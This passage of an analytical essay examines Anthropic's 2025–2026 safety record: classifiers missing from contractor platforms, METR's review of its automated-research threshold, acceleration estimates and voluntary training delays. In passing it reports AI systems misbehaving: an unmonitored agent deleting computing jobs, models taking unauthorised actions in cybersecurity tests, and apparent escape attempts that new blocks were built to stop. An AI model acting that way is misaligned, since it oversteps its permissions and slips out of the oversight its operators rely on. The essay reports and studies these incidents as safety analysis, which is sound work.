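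There was also a second failure on the same platforms in April. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few vendor contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and that the contractors did not reach model weights or customer data. thezvi agrees that weapons work was unlikely and would worry more that someone had trained another model on Mythos Preview's answers to copy its abilities.

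### The search for misuse

Having no log of flagged traffic, Anthropic went back to the transcripts. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the human participants had written during the eleven months and pick out harmful biological content. The Next Web gives the results:

| Group of transcripts | Number | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 | Sorted them by origin |
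| From Anthropic's own teams on the same systems | 757 | Set them aside |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 | Read a random 30 red-teaming transcripts |
| Remainder | 62 | Read all of them |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

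That conclusion is probably right, because few people want to build such a weapon, and anyone who did would have had to find out that the contractor platforms lacked the classifiers. But the search supports the conclusion less firmly than one would think from the numbers.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest point. Red-teamers are employed to ask a model for dangerous things, so an attacker hired as one would have left transcripts that looked like ordinary work. Anthropic itself, in a footnote, named red-teaming as a role that would have given an attacker access. If the random 30 came from the 378, a clean result does not rule out a good deal of misuse. If 35 of the 378 had been genuine attempts, a sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty.

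The shortness of the conversations is also limited reassurance. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 for each of the 50,000 people, which is plenty for someone who needs dozens of queries over several months and is willing to start a new conversation each time. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues in the August report for keeping customers' data for 30 days because the development of a biological weapon may be visible only across many requests. A search that flags transcripts one at a time could miss the same pattern among contractors.

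### A rating corrected after the fact

In August, Anthropic retroactively raised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It explained that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The change is consistent with a search that found no harm, because a risk rating describes what could have happened with the protections in place. The absence of harm could reflect luck or a lack of interested attackers. Finding this gap also led Anthropic to see "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

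This reasoning is sound, and other parts of the August report support it. thezvi points to filters that should have kept transcripts about AI deception out of Anthropic's training data. They were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an AI agent working outside Anthropic's monitoring deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned of the unmonitored agents only from the deletions. In both cases, as with the classifiers, a protection Anthropic relied on was not working, and the failure triggered no alert.

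thezvi concludes that the correction makes it harder to believe any current rating of "very low". For the weapons ratings Anthropic seems to have accepted something like this, since it now rates the present risk there as low too. It did not have to change anything else as a result. Its brief weighing of risks and benefits in February had already rested on the belief that the risks were low, so the paragraph could have stood as written with the corrected rating.

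### Missing the gap and publishing it

One reading of the episode is that Anthropic simply failed as a judge of its own safeguards. It declared them adequate without confirming that the main one was running on a platform that 50,000 people used. It had promised to inventory its surfaces and test for consistency between them, but either it did not do this for the feedback platforms or the measures did not work. It then repeated the error in the February Risk Report, which was a fresh assessment. thezvi finds the duration and scale of such mistakes as troubling as the mistakes themselves.

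The failure also involved no difficult question of science or judgment. Whether a classifier runs on a platform is a matter of fact, unlike whether two jailbreaks a month are too many. An auditor with access to the systems and a list of every route to the models could have found this gap in 2025 without knowing any biology. The yearly re-approval under version 2.2 would have come too late to help, since the first would have been due in May 2026, after the gap had closed and Anthropic had replaced that version of the policy.

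The episode can also be read in Anthropic's favour. Nobody outside the company knew of the gap, and Anthropic published its size, its cause and the unflattering fact about the vendors' screening, then lowered its assessment of its own earlier report. It said it did this partly to prompt other developers to look for the same fault. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. thezvi, initially a sceptic of the Risk Reports, became moderately more positive because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

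That credit has limits. The public learned of the gap about four months after it closed, when the next Risk Report appeared. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic found the problem unaided. In the same month, an outside tip revealed the contractor incident on the same platforms, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains whether the tip also led staff to the missing classifiers.

Both readings can be true, because reporting errors is different from detecting them. The disclosure is good evidence that Anthropic will report an error of this kind once it knows about it, at least when the error appears to have done no harm and is easy to fix. It has not yet had to disclose an error that would make it give up a major model. The eleven months are evidence about how reliably it detects errors. A rule about halting depends more on detection, since a company cannot stop over a shortfall it has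 not noticed.

### Whether version 2.2 would have required restrictions

If someone had told the RSO about the flag in June 2025, the RSO would first have had to decide whether the safeguards on the feedback platforms met the standard. The rules on interim measures and withdrawal would have applied only if the safeguards fell short.

On the most natural reading they did. Anthropic described its deployment standards as covering both customers and employees, and it is hard to see why people hired through a vendor would fall between the two. Fewer safeguards were permissible for trusted users only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and here the screening was poor and the record of flagged traffic did not exist. The criterion on monitoring fails for the same reason. If the vendors' systems counted as a partner's environment, Anthropic also needed a document showing how the models met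 the standard there, and an accurate one would have exposed the gap. (It kept its documents on such environments confidential.)

The RSO had the authority to accept a counterargument. The red-teaming criterion applied only to "generally accessible" systems, which these were not. Anthropic had also read the whole standard as requiring obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and it could have called infiltration of a vendor unlikely. In August it acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired, which weakens that argument, but the policy's wording would not have ruled the argument out in 2025.

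Even on the stricter reading, the consequences would have been modest. The obvious remedy was to change the flag. If that had taken time, Anthropic could have moved the contractors to a weaker model or closed the platforms until the classifiers worked. It would have had no reason to withdraw Opus 4 from customers, because the classifiers were running for them. The rule on pausing training would not have applied either, since only a shortfall in security could trigger it. Closing the platforms might have slowed some training as a side effect, for lack of fresh feedback.

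Finding the gap before the release would have mattered more. The two executives could not properly have approved Opus 4 knowing that one group of users lacked the safeguards, so the launch would have waited until the gap was repaired or ruled not to matter. The new policy was in force for the last two months of the gap, and under it the only stated consequence of a lapse was an account of it in a Risk Report.

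The restrictions in version 2.2 began with the words "In any scenario where we determine", so they depended on Anthropic's own determination. While the classifiers were off, the company believed its safeguards met the standard, so it had no reason to make that determination.

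## Whether the AI research threshold was crossed, 2025 to November 2026

Weak safeguards can lead to a halt only after Anthropic has found that a model is dangerous enough to need them. In May 2025, the company stopped trying to prove that its models were below the threshold for biological weapons and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It kept finding that its models fell short of the threshold for automating AI research until 10 November 2026, when it told prospective shareholders that it had met that threshold.

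The danger from automated AI research is less concrete than the danger from a weapon. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, more powerful systems will arrive sooner, and the people in charge may no longer understand how those systems were built.

### From entry-level work to a doubled pace

Version 2.2 of the scaling policy had two AI research thresholds, which Anthropic had separated in March 2025. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining what the company had done about them.

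Version 3.4 has a single threshold. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff meets it, which is a far more demanding test than the old entry-level one. So does a doubling in the pace of AI progress, for which Zinner lists three conditions:

- The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
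- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it either sees the doubling in finished models or expects it. In November, the company relied on the second condition.

In the policy's illustration, effective compute usually grows ninefold in a year. Because this growth compounds, doubling the pace would meet the threshold of 81-fold growth in a year. A pace 1.5 times the usual one would give 27-fold growth (9 to the power of 1.5), a third of the threshold figure.

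In April 2026, Anthropic specified that the threshold meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities, not of individual researchers' productivity. The wording of version 3.0 could be read either way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the difference is large.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because the algorithms get better. If AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The figure is 2.5 if algorithms normally supply two thirds of the growth. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root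 of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. The figure by November might be nearer ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a related estimate that a fourfold speed-up in labour would raise the pace of progress to about 1.75 times normal. On either estimate, a company whose staff really were twice as productive would still be far from the threshold.

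### A survey of sixteen people

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model scored so near the top on all of the company's tests of research ability that they could no longer show the limits of that ability. Heavy users inside the company reported a median speed-up of two times in their own work, and a mean of more than three. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum user wunan relayed the complaint that Anthropic had offered very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. The same discussion cast doubt on the speed-up figures, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

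In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold either. In the system cards it published with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder, a judgment it called "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, so that it would not rely on such assessments alone. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

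That report covered much of the same ground as an affirmative case, so Anthropic was already doing much of what crossing the threshold would have required. This was a sensible precaution. But the finding made little practical difference at this stage, because Anthropic had said that crossing the lower threshold would require it to produce a document rather than halt.

The main evidence on Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five did not. Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the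 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

### Why METR found the February case inadequate

Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it rated the risk from automated research "very low" in its February Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, sent to the company on 27 April, identifies several faults in the survey. The most damaging is the choice of answers. "Less than 50 per cent" covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds, so the survey would have been unanimous even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent.

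The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, so it considered this a minor issue, along with the small sample. It was more concerned that staff might not be able to answer such questions accurately, because its own controlled trials with software developers had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work.

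One result was also wrong, because one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR did not accept that as a "no". METR wrote that an accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

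METR's other objections would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for the automation of other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

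Anthropic's response addressed the smallest part of METR's criticism. METR expected the company to correct the statement about the missing answer, so it wrote an updated review that dropped one significant and one minor objection but kept its criticisms of the answer scale and the reasoning. METR advised readers to use its original review, which covered the report as Anthropic first published it.

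Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the evidence it published did not establish that, and METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the Risk Report alone. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have months of public use to draw on.

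METR recommended adding an answer option such as "less than 1 per cent", surveying more people and using neutral wording. It also suggested measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Outside testers also had trouble finding tasks that were hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In one open-ended task, for example, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success. Limited further information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly on the existing trend.

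As tests of individual models became less useful, judging whether the threshold had been crossed depended more on how fast each generation improved on the last. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The slope of successive models' scores over time is the rate of improvement, and dividing the recent slope by the earlier one estimates the acceleration.

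In the August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, although it thought its models had since become "a key factor" in sustaining the faster pace. It still rated the risk as low, though according to ai.rud.is it did so with noticeably less conviction than before.

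The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated from its figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

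Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But on the policy's illustrative numbers, the difference is between 76-fold and 81-fold growth in a year, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more, and that the public report understated the acceleration. A bigger problem than the rounding is that the public was not told Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. thezvi similarly complained that throughout the August report, Anthropic concedes objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

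In its 5 November review of this section, METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but that the risk of catastrophe was low. Both can be true because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which a company could reach some time before the danger became serious. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by 15 July.

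The finding might have been harder to defend under version 2.2, which treated doubt about a crossing as a crossing. A company that privately considers a crossing plausible can hardly claim to have ruled one out. The comparison is loose because version 2.2 defined the higher research threshold somewhat differently. Under version 3.4, the same doubt did not lead Anthropic to declare that it had met the threshold.

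### METR's estimate for October

Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up from AI were also approaching two times. Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the card for a Haiku model. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September and asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, but said it was not checking compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

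A much larger study followed on 5 November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators shared their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

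| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, drawing on other evidence too | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only possible errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range came from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise,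 or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The starting point is also uncertain, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, and an ordinary recovery could look like acceleration. But the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in trend seem more likely than a one-time jump.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about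 twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The average is close to Cotra's figure of ten, but the agreement only weakly supports a doubling because METR has found such self-reports unreliable.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That doesn't settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, which also depends on how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase of 0.9. Without AI, the pace would then have been about 1.18 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that by only about 1.6. On these numbers, Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled in a year but was well short of double what it would have been without AI.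 The calculation is rough, since METR's 80 per cent was a guess and AI may already have contributed a little to the earlier pace.

Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The evidence favours that view on the policy's condition about further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year.

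As Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish shares the final judgment with the chief executive. He publicly agreed with much of METR's assessment. Brinsa reports that he thought AI was accelerating the company's work but found it hard to determine by how much.

### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic filed its registration statement for the share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared the wording of the three versions:

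- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it added that it had already missed such an acceleration in the past. This version also warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it disclosed that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It removed the sentence about current models.

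Anthropic said it based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's newest released model at the time, is dated one day earlier. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers.

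The two statements are consistent because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the direction of Anthropic's research as a whole, and the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. That rule is sensible because researchers have to build a model before they can add its score to a trend, so a company that waited for a clear trend would always be responding to work it had already finished.

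But Anthropic's forecast was harder to check than a measurement, and the filing did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic had redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the most important ruling Anthropic had made under its new policy reached the public through a securities filing.

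Anthropic still deserves some credit for the ruling. In July, many of the researchers closest to the data had leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed, and the evidence in November could have supported either finding. A company determined to avoid finding a crossing could have kept reporting "less than a factor of 2" for a few more months. The public offering may have affected the decision, since a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks it knows about. An unwelcome finding is also easier to make when it does not require the company to stop anything.

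### What the policy required next

Under version 3.4, the determination called for a programme of work rather than an automatic halt. Anthropic plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development activity and uses AI to look for insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have the right goals, using adversarial tests and methods that examine the models' internal workings. Its own testers are to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounties combined. Anthropic is to describe its progress in Risk Reports, which are subject to external review.

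This programme addresses the risk, described in Anthropic's filing, that the company "may lose visibility" into processes until no person or group can understand and control them. Carrying out the programme would make a dangerous acceleration easier to notice, but Anthropic can keep training and releasing models while it does the work.

The two duties to delay in the policy's appendix on competitors could still lead to a halt. Both depend on facts about competitors that the determination did not establish. The determination also left open to interpretation whether the duties applied yet. They apply once Anthropic has developed a highly capable model or is about to, but the company had met the threshold although none of its models did, and it had not specified how soon it expected one that would. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports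 would follow.

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had found that a model had crossed the higher research threshold, it would have had to apply protections beyond ASL-3, which it had not fully specified, adopt interim measures, or withdraw the model. The two executives might well have approved interim measures, so a stop was far from certain even then. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic did announce a delay in training, but its policy did not require one.

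## Delays and withheld models that no rule required

The delay of 30 November is the best evidence so far that Anthropic can hold back when nothing requires it to. It was one of several such decisions in 2026. Anthropic also kept a finished model from the general public and stopped some training over the summer.

### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November until January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models called for "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company mainly wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as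 people intend. He added that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), staff will spend those weeks fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning the data and practice tasks used in training, and replacing outside software with their own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

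Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be half of Anthropic's lead. The real loss is smaller, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted by Slashdot. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that existing models stay on sale.

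The scaling policy's duty to delay depends on a clear lead, so Amodei's description of a close race suggests that it did not apply. The old pause rule in version 2.2 probably would not have applied either, since Anthropic did not say that its security had fallen below ASL-3. Anthropic did more than either version of the policy required, at its own discretion.

### Which releases stopped

In the same essay, Amodei announced a pause in releases, separate from the six-week pause in pretraining. In passages quoted by Johnson (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He gave no length for this pause. Some news reports confused the two pauses, including Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, which describes a six-week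 delay to a model's public release.

Anthropic had found that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Amodei didn't say which models Anthropic had delayed, when the pause began or what the standard was. His wording suggests the pause was still in force on 30 November. It covered general release, so Anthropic might still have been able to offer a new model to selected customers.

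He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which he again did not name. Staff could use it only in limited ways while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Internal deployment matters because a model can speed up research, or misbehave, inside the company before any customer uses it.

The 14-day wait addresses the same danger. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait two weeks after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and acknowledged that it was much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's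 advantage. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier.

### Mythos Preview and Model 2

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was too good at hacking. The company said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first offered it only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies, through Project Glasswing. The scaling policy's thresholds for weapons and automated research do not cover hacking, so they did not require Anthropic to limit the release.

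On 28 May, Anthropic reported "swift progress" on stronger safeguards and said it would offer models of similar ability to all customers within weeks. By 24 July, it had released Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes as the company's most capable general-access model. Fable 5 was presumably the wide release promised in May. If so, the restriction lasted less than four months.

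Anthropic probably gave up a good deal of revenue by restricting Mythos Preview before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. But its own staff still had access, and Anthropic wrote in its risk assessment of the model that they used it "heavily" for coding, generating data and other work. The restriction therefore protected the public from one kind of misuse while the model continued to contribute to development. It also failed to keep out vendor contractors, who accessed the model without permission that April.

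The second withheld model is weaker evidence of restraint. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it had no current plans to release "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi notes that this improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which had equaled several ordinary releases. Anthropic's staff also used Model 2 heavily.

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. It did not say it withheld Model 2 because the model was too dangerous to sell. An AI analyst quoted in the same article saw a risk that a company could extend its lead by keeping its strongest model for internal use while rivals slow down.

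### The partial pause of the summer

Anthropic had stopped some training earlier in the year after problems arose. In July, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. The models were deliberately run without their normal safeguards against hacking, and in one case an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet.

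According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around these environments. By 1 September, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained off pending manual review or better monitoring.

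Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a system to block apparent escape attempts and alert a person, and had cut most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

This is better evidence than the November delay in one respect. Anthropic left some environments off when it restarted training, which suggests that it was checking them individually and not just waiting for a date. But it acted after public embarrassment, and while OpenAI was making similar pauses after more serious incidents of its own.

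### What would end each delay

No rule in the scaling policy required any of these measures, and Anthropic made every decision itself. Amodei mostly wrote "we", which leaves unclear who decided and whether anyone disagreed. The cases differ more in how they end and in whether an outsider could check them.

| Measure | What ended it or would end it | Could an outsider tell whether the condition was met? |
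|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress, in January or later | No. Someone with access could check individual repairs, but not whether they add up to enough |
| Pause in general releases | The misuse classifiers reach the standard Anthropic wants | Only in part. Outsiders can attack the classifiers after a launch, without knowing the standard |
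| Limit on internal use of one model | Anthropic gave no specific condition beyond further testing and stronger controls | No |
| 14-day wait | Two weeks pass | Yes, with access to training dates and records of how staff use the model |
| Restriction of Mythos Preview | Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough | Only in part, by attacking the safeguards after the wider release |
| Model 2 | Nothing, since Anthropic set no condition for release | There is nothing to check |
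| Summer pause in some training | Manual review or better monitoring of the environments | Only with access to the environments and the reviews |

The shortest of the planned delays is the easiest to check because it ends on a date. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. By late November, according to Johnson, Anthropic had given "employee-like access" to METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Such evaluators could catch a researcher using a new model on day nine of the shortest delay, but they could show that Anthropic had ended the pretraining delay too soon only if it had first told them what would count as enough.

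### The same six weeks under a rule

A required pause and a discretionary delay can look the same while they last. Suppose Anthropic's security staff find ten ways a skilled thief could reach the weights of the next model, and on 1 December the company delays pretraining to fix them. By 12 January, staff have fixed nine. The tenth needs new hardware that will not arrive until April, and a rival has just released a stronger model.

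Suppose also that a published rule forbids pretraining while any such weakness remains, so the pause lasts until April. To start in January, Anthropic would have to break the rule, amend it or decide that the tenth weakness doesn't count. Anyone who learned of this could check the decision against the published rule.

Without the rule, Amodei can decide that nine repairs out of ten are enough and let training begin on 13 January. He might be right, if the tenth weakness is minor. But even if he is wrong, nobody could accuse the company of breaking its word, because it had promised only to satisfy itself. thezvi complained more generally that the rewritten policy left "no commitments, only statements of intent".

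For the first six weeks, the same staff make the same repairs and the pretraining run waits, whether or not a rule requires the delay. A rule makes a difference only once the delay becomes costly and Anthropic wants to end it. A voluntary six-week delay is therefore poor evidence of whether Anthropic would keep waiting beyond that point.

A pause required by a rule can also end too soon. If staff had fixed all ten problems by 20 December, the required pause would have ended even if they suspected an eleventh, though a cautious company could choose to keep waiting.

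### From a delay to a halt

The argument for taking these measures seriously is that Anthropic made sacrifices to carry them out. It restricted a model that customers wanted and reassigned people whose job was to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, the forum user RogerDearnaley argued that the staff transfers made this more than a delay.

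Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's original schedule. A third commenter replied that a sham would be so egregious that someone inside would expose it. That is a reasonable argument against an outright lie, especially with so many staff changing jobs. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that Anthropic did delay but gave up little by doing so.

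Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes does not, while at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although rumours of a breakthrough against encryption were also circulating.

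Even if every delay hurt Anthropic, an open-ended halt would go much further. Anthropic knew roughly what it would lose from each delay, and its engineers knew how to approach the problems they were working on. In a halt over a danger nobody knew how to fix, the company would have to let rivals overtake it without knowing when it could resume. RogerDearnaley, who defends Anthropic, does not expect Anthropic to halt alone. The commenter reasons that if the chance of a good outcome were 80 per cent with Anthropic moving fast and only 60 per cent with anyone else, stopping unilaterally would be a bad bet.

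Amodei makes a similar distinction. In September, he wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He then added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

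Amodei's promise to stop goes further than the policy, which says only that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause. It also puts safety above competition, since he would stop even though the worry about authoritarian states was just as strong. But the promise applies only if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely at all. A company could still believe that safe AI was possible while the model it was training was unsafe, and the promise would not cover that case.

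## Does judging its own safeguards make a halt unlikely?

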